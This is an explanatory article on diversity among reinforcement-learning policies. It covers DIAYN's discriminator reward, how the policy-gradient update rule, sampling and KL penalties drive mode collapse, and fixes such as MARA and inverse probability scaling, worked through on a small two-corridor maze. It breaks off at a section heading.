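# Diversity in policies trained on a single reward: DIAYN, weight-cosine penalties and how far they reach

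## What it means for two policies to differ

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many tasks have several equally good solutions. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Most training methods produce only one solution, as *Trajectory First* (2025) notes, while people and animals solve the same task in qualitatively different ways. Research on policy diversity tries to find the other solutions. One well-known method, DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), rewards a neural network for behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Another, the weight-cosine penalty, pushes the weights of two networks apart, regardless of how the networks behave. How much useful variety to expect from either method depends on what "different" means.

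### A maze with two corridors

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. One complete run, such as a trip through a maze, is an episode. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the return in the simplest case as the sum of the rewards in an episode. Often later rewards count for less, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training aims to maximize the average return.

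A maze of eight open cells is enough to show most of what follows:

```
U1    U2    U3
S    wall    G
L1    L2    L3
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach the goal G. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, a common way to get an agent out of a maze quickly. The routes up-right-right-down and down-right-right-up both reach the goal with an undiscounted return of −4, or −3.44 with γ = 0.9, and no route does better.

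A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For this maze, a table with seven rows would be enough, one for each cell where the agent still has to move. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the probabilities instead. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) write them as θ in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*.

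A finite problem of this sort always has at least one optimal policy and may have many. Here, going up or down at S is optimal, as is any random mixture of the two. The reward intentionally does not determine which to choose. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends using reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how.

Policies can also be described by where they spend their time. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) defines the state visitation distribution as the probability of being in each state, averaged over the time steps of an episode. A trip through the upper corridor spends one time step in each of S, U1, U2, U3 and G, so each gets 1/5 and the lower cells get zero. The occupancy measure counts pairs of state and action instead, usually discounted so that later time steps weigh less. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis,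 2025) builds on the occupancy measure, partly because the expected return is an average of the reward under it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty about an outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (one bit). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero.

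Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty that remains once S is known. Suppose a fair coin sets z to 1 or 2, and the policy network receives z as an extra input for the whole episode. The network's behaviour at a fixed z is called a skill. An observer who did not see the coin watches which corridor the agent takes and guesses z.

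| Skill 1 takes the upper corridor | Skill 2 takes the upper corridor | Uncertainty left about z | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | never | 0 | 0.693 |
| 9 times in 10 | 1 time in 10 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| half the time | half the time | 0.693 | 0 |
| always | always | 0.693 | 0 |

In the bottom two rows, one pair of skills chooses the corridor as randomly as possible and the other chooses it with no randomness. The two rows score the same because mutual information measures only the variation that depends on z.

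The measured difference also depends on what the observer sees. If the observer sees one random moment of the episode, two times in five that moment is the start or the goal, which both skills visit. Those moments don't help the observer identify the skill, so even the perfectly separated pair in the top row drops to 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416 nats. This is close to the setup in *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), where DIAYN's classifier guesses the skill from single states.

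### Weights, actions and visited states

Two policies can differ in their weights, in the actions they take in given states, or in the states they visit, and these differences are only loosely related.

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute exactly the same probabilities, for example when one is a copy of the other with its hidden units renumbered. Fraschini and colleagues describe large, distant regions of weight space that all produce the same behaviour. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), who study teams of robots, conclude in *System Neural Diversity* that diversity has to be measured from the networks' outputs. In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) raise the same objection to methods that spread policies out in weight space, and think it is strongest for networks with many more parameters than the task needs.

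One can compare two policies by their actions, listing what each does in a fixed set of states. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) represents policies this way, so the policy of a robot with six motors, checked in 20 states, becomes a list of 120 numbers. If the policies have no randomness and the lists cover every state of a finite problem, the lists match if and only if the policies are the same. Comparing random policies requires a distance between probability distributions, and the choice of distance affects the result. Bettini and colleagues compare two bell curves with different centres as both get narrower. The commonly used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence goes to infinity, while the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, approaches the distance between the centres. Under KL,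 two robots that steer almost identically therefore become infinitely different once neither has any randomness.

Two policies can choose different actions in some states and still visit the same states. If we take the policy that goes up at S and change its actions in L1, L2 and L3, the new policy differs from the old one in three of the seven cells, but their episodes are the same because neither policy reaches those cells. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that the backgammon program TD-Gammon plays exceptionally well even though it may choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, because those positions do not come up in games against experts.

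Different actions can also have the same effect in states that the agent does visit. At S, left and right both run into a wall. A policy that presses left at S half the time and otherwise goes up averages a return of −5, and it visits the same cells at the same rates as a policy that presses right instead of left. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup. If the cup does not move, an onlooker cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing. They therefore designed DIAYN to distinguish skills by states. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) describe a player in a football simulation who stands idle far from the attack. Random actions from that one player produce a high action-based diversity score, even though the team's strategy has not changed.

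Conversely, a tiny difference in actions can almost completely change where the agent goes. If two policies choose the same sensible directions in all six corridor cells, but one goes up at S and the other goes down, they agree in six cells out of seven and visit no corridor cell in common. Small differences also compound over long episodes. Fraschini and colleagues cite a theoretical limit on how far the visits of two policies can diverge, equal to the number of steps times the largest KL divergence between their actions in any state. For 1,000 steps and a largest divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is 10 nats, which rules out very little.

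Comparing policies by their occupancy measures detects more differences than comparing the states they visit, but fewer than comparing their actions in every state. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis state that, under standard assumptions, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the policy can be recovered by dividing the frequency of a state-action pair by the total frequency of its state. In a cell that the agent never enters, this is zero divided by zero. The occupancy measure therefore reflects whether the agent pressed left or right at S but not the rewritten actions in the lower corridor, and the state visitation distribution reflects neither.

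Nor do different visits need to bring a different return, as the two corridors show. And there is a further difficulty, which is that two visitation distributions can be distinct without anything indicating how far apart they are. Fu and colleagues drew five optimal routes across a five-by-five grid, from the top left corner to the bottom right. Routes 1 and 2 both zigzag along the diagonal, and route 3 follows the edge. A person would call the first two similar. The usual action-based measures give a different answer:

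| Measure | Routes 1 and 2 (look alike) | Routes 1 and 3 (look different) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of actions | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between actions | 2.65 | 1 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between states | 2.83 | 4.90 |
| Earth mover's distance between states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Two of the action measures cannot distinguish the cases, and the third ranks them in the wrong order. Comparing visitation distributions also fails on this grid. Route 3 shares no cells with route 4 or route 5, so both count as equally different from it, although route 4 stays on the same side of the grid as route 3. Fu and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the visited states. This works well on a grid, where everyone agrees what distance means. For camera images, someone must first supply or learn a distance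 measure, which then determines what counts as different.

### Why anyone wants several solutions

The most practical reason is that the environment may change after training. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, give the example of a forest with several paths, where an agent that has memorised only the shortest path fails once something blocks it. In the maze, if a rock is placed in U2, the upper policy walks to U1 and pushes against the rock until the episode ends, while the lower policy still scores −4. Their procedure for a new environment, called K-shot adaptation, is to run each of K trained policies for one episode and keep the best. The maze requires only two episodes. The procedure works only if at least one policy still succeeds after the change, and a wall on every side of G would make them all fail.

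Exploration is another reason to want different policies. Where reward is sparse, the agent gets no signal until it happens to reach the goal, and a collection of behaviours that lead to different places makes that more likely. Eysenbach and colleagues propose reusing these behaviours as skills that a second, higher-level policy chooses among, which reduces the number of decisions a task requires. Crossing fifty copies of the small maze, joined end to end, takes 200 moves, but a policy that can choose "upper corridor" or "lower corridor" as a single action needs only 50 decisions.

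Sometimes the purpose of having different policies is to let a person choose between them. Masood and Doshi-Velez give the example of a clinician who knows that several small doses and one large dose work about equally well, and who also knows whether the patient will remember the small ones. They trained four treatment policies on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, where each action was a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. All four had an estimated value of about 9.33, against 9.29 for the clinicians' own decisions. The small lead means little, because the estimates come from old records and no patient received the treatments. One policy kept almost entirely to a low drug dose with a medium amount of fluid, while two others gave more weight to medium and high drug doses. The policies' estimated values alone would not show these differences.

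### One random policy or a set of policies

A single policy that tosses a fair coin at S uses both corridors, and so does a pair of policies with one for each corridor. Fraschini and colleagues describe a set of policies by its mixture occupancy, the average of the members' visitation distributions, which is the same in both cases: 1/5 each for S and G, and 1/10 for each corridor cell. Only with the pair, though, can someone choose the corridor by choosing the policy. A set of policies can also be held in a single network that takes the extra input z.

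This matters in U2, where the rock makes the coin-tosser get stuck in half of its episodes until someone retrains it. With the pair, one trial of each policy is enough to discard the upper one permanently.

For other purposes, people want a single random policy. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers requests such as reversing a list in Python, which many pieces of code do correctly, and the search for drug molecules, where several candidates may share the highest score. In both cases, the user wants to draw repeatedly from one policy and keep getting different correct answers.

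However, random actions do not guarantee that an agent visits varied states. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) makes claims about how random a policy's actions are under its training method, ReMAC, and separately checks how widely the agent travels. It pools 50,500 visited states per training run and estimates their entropy from the distances between neighbouring points. ReMAC showed no consistent gain in this entropy over soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that already rewards the agent for acting randomly.

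Randomness also lowers return when it is spread over every state, because random moves in the middle of a corridor waste steps, while a random choice at the fork does not. Masood and Doshi-Velez tested this on a small navigation task with a pit between the agent and the goal and one optimal route around each side. A single policy with a strong bonus for random actions got around the pit by various routes, none of them optimal. When they weakened or removed the bonus, it found only one way around. Independent training runs from different random starting weights also found only one side, and often missed the goal. Their method, which trains policies one after another and rewards each for following trajectories unlike those of earlier policies, found both optimal routes.

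## Why maximising one reward tends to leave one behaviour

In the maze with two corridors, going up and going down at S give exactly the same return, yet a trained agent usually does only one. Researchers use the terms "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse" for the loss of the other good behaviours during training. The collapse depends partly on the reward, but also on the rule that updates the policy and on chance, because training uses a limited number of samples.

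### Ties and near-ties

The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure ρ, the expected count of each state-action pair: J = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a). An agent that takes the upper corridor with probability λ and the lower one otherwise has an expected return of −4λ − 4(1 − λ), which is −4 for every λ.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always gives the same correct answer reaches the maximum of 1, as does one that gives all the correct answers equally often. Once all the probability is on correct answers, the gradient does not push the model towards any particular way of dividing it among them.

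In a finite problem, the possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides and corners, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. If two corners tie for the maximum, so does every point on the line between them.

A tiny difference in reward breaks the tie. Suppose one cell of the lower corridor gives a reward of −1.001 instead of −1. The return becomes −4 − 0.001(1 − λ), and only λ = 1 is optimal. An agent that splits its trips evenly loses an average of 0.0005 per episode. Many people would accept that loss to have a second route, but the expected return has no term for having one.

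When rewards vary continuously, two behaviours rarely earn exactly the same reward, so the objective alone implies a single behaviour. But many answers tie for the highest reward if they are only marked right or wrong, and the objective then allows any amount of variety among them, so collapse in those cases needs another explanation.

### Three actions, two of them equally good

Training reaches an optimum through many small changes to the policy. A single decision with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0, shows how these changes affect a tie between the two best actions. The policy stores a number θ_i, called a logit, for each action i and computes the action's probability with the softmax formula, p_i = exp(θ_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ) over all actions. The starting probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the expected reward J is 0.6.

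Policy gradient methods move each parameter in proportion to its effect on J. For a softmax, each logit moves at the rate p_i(r_i − J), where r_i − J, the advantage, is how much better the action is than the current average. The three logits start moving at 0.16, 0.08 and −0.24. The two good actions have the same advantage, but the logit of action 1 rises twice as fast because the policy chooses action 1 twice as often.

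The quantity exp(−θ_1) changes at the rate −exp(−θ_1) p_1 (1 − J), which equals −(1 − J)/Z because exp(−θ_1) p_1 = 1/Z. For action 2, exp(−θ_2) falls at the same rate, so the difference between the two quantities never changes.

If the starting logits are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, exp(−θ_1) starts at 2.5 and exp(−θ_2) at 5. The difference stays at 2.5 and exp(−θ_1) is always positive, so exp(−θ_2) can never fall below 2.5, which puts an upper limit on θ_2. The logit of the failing action falls without limit. Since the rates of change of the three logits always add up to zero, θ_1 must rise without limit, and action 1 ends with all the probability.

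| Training time | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (fails) | Ratio of action 1 to action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.687 | 0.213 | 0.100 | 3.2 |
| 62 | 0.881 | 0.109 | 0.010 | 8.1 |
| 540 | 0.958 | 0.041 | 0.001 | 23 |
| 5,100 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 72 |

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At 90% success, action 2 is still slightly more likely than it was at the start. Nearly all of the fall in its probability comes later, while the policy removes its last few failures. The fall slows as J approaches 1, because the advantages shrink, and the ratio between the two good actions' probabilities ends up growing with the square root of time. If the two actions had started exactly equal, they would have stayed equal, but any initial lead grows until one action dominates.

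The natural gradient keeps both good actions. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, which for a softmax cancels the factor p_i, so each logit moves at a rate of r_i − J. The logits of the two good actions both start rising at a rate of 0.4 and always rise together. Their probabilities therefore stay in the ratio 2:1, and the policy ends at 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The rewards and starting point are the same as before, so the complete loss of action 2 under the ordinary gradient comes from the update rule.

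If one action has a higher reward than the others, the natural gradient still concentrates the policy on it. After time t, each action's probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(r_i t), where r_i is the action's reward. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio of the better action's probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 every 10 units of time. A neural network shares its weights between many states and actions, so its updates follow neither formula exactly.

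### The effect of sampling

Both calculations use the exact gradient, but in practice training estimates it from samples. Suppose two actions each have reward 1 and probability 0.5. The simplest method, REINFORCE, draws an action and raises its log-probability in proportion to the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, one draw of action 1 raises its probability to about 0.525.

Action 1 is now more likely to be drawn again, but another draw of it would move the logarithm of the ratio by only 0.095, while a draw of action 2 would move it back by 0.105. These effects cancel on average, since 0.525 × 0.095 = 0.475 × 0.105, so the log-ratio takes a random walk with nothing to bring it back to an even split. The walk almost stops when one action becomes very unlikely. If action 2 has a probability of 0.01, 99 draws in 100 are of action 1, and each changes the log-ratio by only 0.002. A policy that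 reaches this point will probably stay there for the rest of training.

Most methods subtract an average reward before updating the policy, so the policy doesn't change when every sampled action earns the same reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. A group with only correct answers produces no update. In a group with some failures, GRPO reinforces a correct answer once for each time it appears, so an answer that appears three times is reinforced three times as much as one that appears once.

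Lochab and colleagues watched this happen in a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained a softmax policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with five runs for each starting point:

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which one took over | Entropy left among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the initial leader, in all five runs | 16% of the maximum |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the initial leader, in all five runs | 32% of the maximum |
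| 1 : 1 : 1 | one output in three runs, each of the others in one | collapsed in every run |

The last row is the best evidence for chance as a separate cause, because exact gradients would have kept the three outputs equal.

Training can also lose a correct answer because it is rarely sampled. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and when it is missing, updates that favour other correct answers reduce its probability. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible below a certain probability. Recovery is still possible in principle, since an answer with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in 1,250 groups, but few training runs return to the same question that often. Lochab and colleagues also compare the process to Pólya's urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of its colour. The comparison fits the role of early luck better than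 the final loss, because in the standard urn the proportions settle at random values and no colour disappears.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The usual repair is to add a bonus for randomness, so that training maximizes Σ p_i r_i + αH(p), where H is the entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference. That requires r_i − α ln p_i to be the same for every action, which gives

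p_i = exp(r_i / α) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Language-model training more often starts from an existing model, the reference policy, and penalizes departures from it. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i / p_ref,i). The same argument now gives

p_i = p_ref,i exp(r_i / β) / Z.

The numbers α and β act as temperatures, so lowering them makes the policy more sensitive to differences in reward. The table compares two actions, with a reference policy that chooses the first one 20% of the time.

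| Objective | Rewards | Probability of the first action at temperature 0.1 | At temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 1.0 and 0.9 | 73% | 99.995% |
| KL penalty | 1.0 and 0.9 | 40% | 99.98% |
| Entropy bonus | equal | 50% | 50% |
| KL penalty | equal | 20% | 20% |

If the two good actions in the three-action example have equal rewards, an entropy bonus would bring them back to the same probability at any α above zero, while a KL penalty would preserve the reference policy's preference between them, however small β is. If their rewards differ, the effect of either method depends heavily on the temperature. The KL penalty would make the two actions equally likely at β = 0.072, but with a third good action, generally no single β would make all three equally likely.

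*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same KL optimum but concludes that mode collapse is impossible, because every action the reference policy might take keeps some probability. These probabilities do stay positive, but they can be far too small to matter. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a paper on image generators, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that as β goes to zero, all the probability moves to one output, provided that a single output is best.

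The natural gradient formula, starting probability times exp(r_i t), is also the KL optimum with β = 1/t and the starting policy as the reference. Training for longer under that update rule is therefore the same as weakening the KL penalty.

A higher temperature α would preserve more variety, but the entropy bonus also rewards wrong answers. If there are a million wrong answers for each correct one, the optimal policy is right only 2% of the time at α = 0.1. Lowering α to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%, but a correct answer with a reward of 0.9 is then about one-seventh as likely as one with a reward of 1.0. In the toy problem of Lochab and colleagues, the probability of wrong outputs also grew with the strength of the bonus. They state a theorem that a small enough bonus leaves no probability on wrong answers. This conflicts with the formula, which gives each wrong answer a positive weight of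 exp(0) at every α, although the probability of a wrong answer can be negligible.

### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the KL formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that, with common settings, even a perfectly trained policy would usually concentrate on one kind of output. If the rewards differ and β is small, the highest-reward output gets nearly all the probability. If the rewards are equal, a correct answer that was rare in the reference policy stays just as rare relative to the other correct answers. Better exploration or a better optimizer would not help, because the optimal policy itself has little variety.

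The formula predicted their simulations well. In one, with 100 possible outputs, the reference policy gave more probability to a peak with reward 0.75 than to a peak with reward 1.0. The formula predicted a switch to the higher-reward peak at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

They then asked a language model with three billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one of the ordinary runs. In most of them that number was 1, which the original model already gave more often.

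This experiment shows collapse clearly, but it does not fit the explanation as well as the simulations do. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that produces only 1s is near that optimum only if the original model rarely produced 2s, and a run that produces only 2s is far from it. Update rules and sampling noise, as in the three-action example, explain such runs more easily. The version published the following year, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), attributes the collapse to the objective, regardless of the optimization algorithm. This is correct about the optimum but cannot explain runs that end far from it.

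Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimal policy gives good answers equal probability. From the sampled answers above a chosen quality threshold, MARA picks the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor. Every other answer y above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β ln(p_ref(anchor) / p_ref(y)). If the reference probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.139, which exactly cancels the effect of its lower reference probability.

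With MARA, many runs of the number task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On creative questions, one version of MARA averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, against 4.0 for GRPO, but both scored the same on a measure based on similarity of meaning, and lower than the original model. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found 1,796 high-scoring molecules and a standard method found 1,614, with standard deviations between runs of 210 and 407 respectively.

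Other researchers, including Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives the same explanation. The reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's own samples, while the forward one averages over samples from the target. When fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, the reverse divergence favours covering one peak and the forward one favours spreading over both.

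GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds for a single bell curve because it cannot match two peaks. A flexible policy can match both exactly, which makes both divergences zero. This is a good reply about the result of perfect training, but a weaker one about the training process, because the policy learns only from its own samples. Liu and colleagues point out that outputs the policy no longer samples stop contributing to the gradient, so training can miss a peak that the target contains.

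### Random actions on the way to one outcome

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, with 35 paths to destination A and 7 to B. They trained an agent on it using GRPO with an entropy bonus. The agent found both destinations early in training, but soon went to A nearly 100% of the time.

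Entropy over paths shows why the bonus does little here. A policy that uses all 35 paths to A equally, and never goes to B, has an entropy of ln 35, or 3.56 nats. A policy that splits evenly between one path to A and one path to B has 0.69 nats. Including the 7 paths to B raises the maximum only from 3.56 to 3.74 nats, so visiting B at all adds little to the bonus. If the bonus covers the entropy of whole paths, the optimal policy uses every successful path equally often and still goes to A five times as often as to B. Training went well beyond 5 to 1, so the bonus did not stop the feedback in the updates either.

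Language models can also converge on a few solutions. Lochab and colleagues note that this may happen even while the model remains uncertain about each next word. The same proof can be worded in many ways, so a bonus for varied word choice rewards rewording it.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues trace the problem to the factor p_i, the probability of outcome i, in the ordinary gradient. Their main theorem is that, for a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes, the log of the probability ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where a is the advantage. This is the rule from the three-action example. An outcome that is slightly ahead gets larger updates, which put it further ahead.

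Some of the paper's broader claims are too strong. The abstract describes the log-ratio as changing in proportion to the difference in reward, which is true of the natural gradient but not of the rule in the theorem. It also describes the divergence as exponential, but the tied actions in the example diverge only with the square root of time.

The paper's proof leaves out entropy bonuses and KL penalties, so it doesn't support the paper's further claim that they make no difference to the result. With an entropy bonus, the optimum for tied outcomes is an even split. The action that leads at first also doesn't always win. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the second action may pull ahead early on. But once failures are rare enough, J rises above 0.9, the second action's advantage becomes negative, and the exact gradient slowly moves probability back to the best action.

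The proposed fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Each logit then changes at the rate r_i − p_i Σr, where Σr is the sum of all outcomes' rewards. In the three-action example, the initial rates become 0.2, 0.6 and −0.8, so the less likely good action catches up with the other. The policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, here 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

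A policy that chooses outcomes in proportion to their reward splits its choices evenly among the correct outcomes when rewards are right-or-wrong. With graded rewards, this is a different goal from maximising reward. If two outcomes have a reward of 1 and a thousand have a reward of 0.1, the policy chooses one of the two best only about 2% of the time.

The method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the current group. If six answers in a group of eight reach A and two reach B, each answer that reaches A receives 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each that reaches B receives 1/0.25, or 4, so both outcomes receive a total of 8. A lower limit on the estimated share keeps the rewards for rare outcomes from becoming too large. An outcome that doesn't appear in the group receives no reward.

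On the grid with 35 paths to one destination and 7 to the other, this kept the agent reaching both about equally often, although it still used only a few of the paths to each. In a second grid world with several equally good regions, GRPO converged on one region, while the scaled version found all of them. The distance to the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four.

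Sinha and colleagues also trained a language model with four billion parameters on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which one can list every valid answer. The table gives the share of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

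These are large improvements, though the result for the graphs depends on the settings. Recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and lower limit, and the headline figure is the best of these. In a search for drug molecules, scaling raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580, using 10,000 evaluations in both cases.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated shares become unreliable when there are very many outcomes or a continuous range of them, and that the method does not directly suit algorithms that learn from estimated values instead of counted outcomes. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two episodes have the same outcome. Puzzles and grid destinations come with such a rule, but someone would have to invent one for a walking robot, because every episode is slightly different.

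## How DIAYN rewards behaviours that can be told apart

DIAYN trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to predict from the agent's state which skill is running. The policy receives more reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the correct skill, so nobody has to define what counts as a different outcome, even for a walking robot. Eysenbach and colleagues released the method in 2018 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. They designed it for an agent that first practises without a task reward and is given a task later.

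### The training loop

Training starts with a set number of skills, 50 in several of the experiments, and a prior p(z), which is the probability of drawing each skill. DIAYN makes all skills equally likely. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. Draw a skill z from p(z) and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Give the policy network the current state s and the skill z, and draw an action from π(a | s, z).
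3. Let the environment move to its next state s′, and have the discriminator compute q(z | s′), the probability that z is the skill that is running.
4. Give the policy the reward r = log q(z | s′) − log p(z).
5. Update the policy with soft actor-critic to earn more of this reward, and update the discriminator by gradient descent to guess better.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. With two equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.5 and the reward is ln(2q):

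| Probability given to the right skill | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

DIAYN's reward is zero when the discriminator guesses uniformly among the skills, and strongly negative when it is confidently wrong. With N skills, the maximum reward is log N (*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, 2021), which is 3.91 nats for 50 skills.

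Suppose the discriminator always gives a probability of 0.9 to one of the two skills and is right nine times in ten. The average reward is then 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.37 nats. DIAYN's average reward estimates the mutual information, so this figure equals the mutual information for two skills that each stay in their own corridor nine times in ten.

The loop amplifies small differences between skills. Suppose that in the two-corridor maze, skill 1 starts out taking the upper corridor 60% of the time and skill 2 takes it 40% of the time. A discriminator that has learned these rates gives skill 1 a probability of 0.6 in the upper cells. Skill 1 then earns ln 1.2 = 0.18 per step in the upper corridor and ln 0.8 = −0.22 in the lower one, and the rewards are reversed for skill 2. Each skill shifts towards its own corridor, the discriminator becomes more certain, and the difference in reward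 grows. Under an ordinary task reward, this kind of feedback removes one of two good behaviours, but here it separates them because a corridor becomes less rewarding for one skill as the other takes it over.

Both skills visit S and G, so those cells give a reward of zero. With no task reward, a fully trained skill would therefore walk back and forth in its corridor until the episode timed out, rather than enter the goal.

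The policy and the discriminator both do better when the states the policy visits reveal the skill. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a cooperative game and contrast it with adversarial methods, in which the networks have opposing objectives and training is often unstable.

### The objective and its lower bound

The reward comes from an objective with three terms:

F = I(S;Z) + H[A | S] − I(A;Z | S)

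I(S;Z) is the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. H[A | S] is the entropy of the actions in each state when all the skills are pooled. I(A;Z | S) measures how much an action reveals about the skill once the state is known, and DIAYN subtracts it so that skills differ in the states they visit.

If one skill pressed left against the wall at S and the other pressed right, for example, the reward would stay at zero.

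To reach different corridors, one skill must go up at S and the other down, so the subtracted term can be as high as 0.69 nats at this fork. The skills make up for this loss on later steps, where they can take the same actions in different places.

Writing out both mutual informations simplifies the objective:

I(S;Z) = H[Z] − H[Z | S]

I(A;Z | S) = H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z]

After substitution, H[A | S] cancels:

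F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

A uniform prior over the N skills keeps H[Z] at its maximum, log N. H[Z | S] falls as the skills become easier to tell apart. H[A | S, Z] is the randomness of each skill's own actions, which soft actor-critic already rewards with a weight α that Eysenbach and colleagues set to 0.1.

The remaining difficulty is H[Z | S]. Its exact value depends on p(z | s), the true probability of each skill given the state, and computing that would require a sum over all skills and states. DIAYN uses the discriminator's q(z | s) instead. For any state, with z drawn from p(z | s),

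E[log p(z | s)] − E[log q(z | s)] = KL(p(z | s) ‖ q(z | s)) ≥ 0.

Replacing p with q can therefore only lower the result, which gives the variational lower bound:

F ≥ H[A | S, Z] + E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

The term in brackets is the reward from step 4. If the true probabilities in every state are 0.9 and 0.1 but a half-trained discriminator gives 0.6 and 0.4, the average reward is 0.14 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.37 nats. The average reward therefore underestimates how distinct the skills are when the discriminator is poor. Improving the discriminator closes this gap, and improving the policy raises the bound.

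Mutual information is symmetric, so I(S;Z) also equals H[S] − H[S | Z]. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form to explain that, under this objective, the skills together should visit many states while each skill visits few.

DIAYN's objective does not measure whether a behaviour is useful or informative. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built a five-state example in which one action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. They worked out the exact optimum, so the result is not due to imperfect training. In every optimal set of skills, the agent learns the fact at most half the time.

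### Why log p(z) stays

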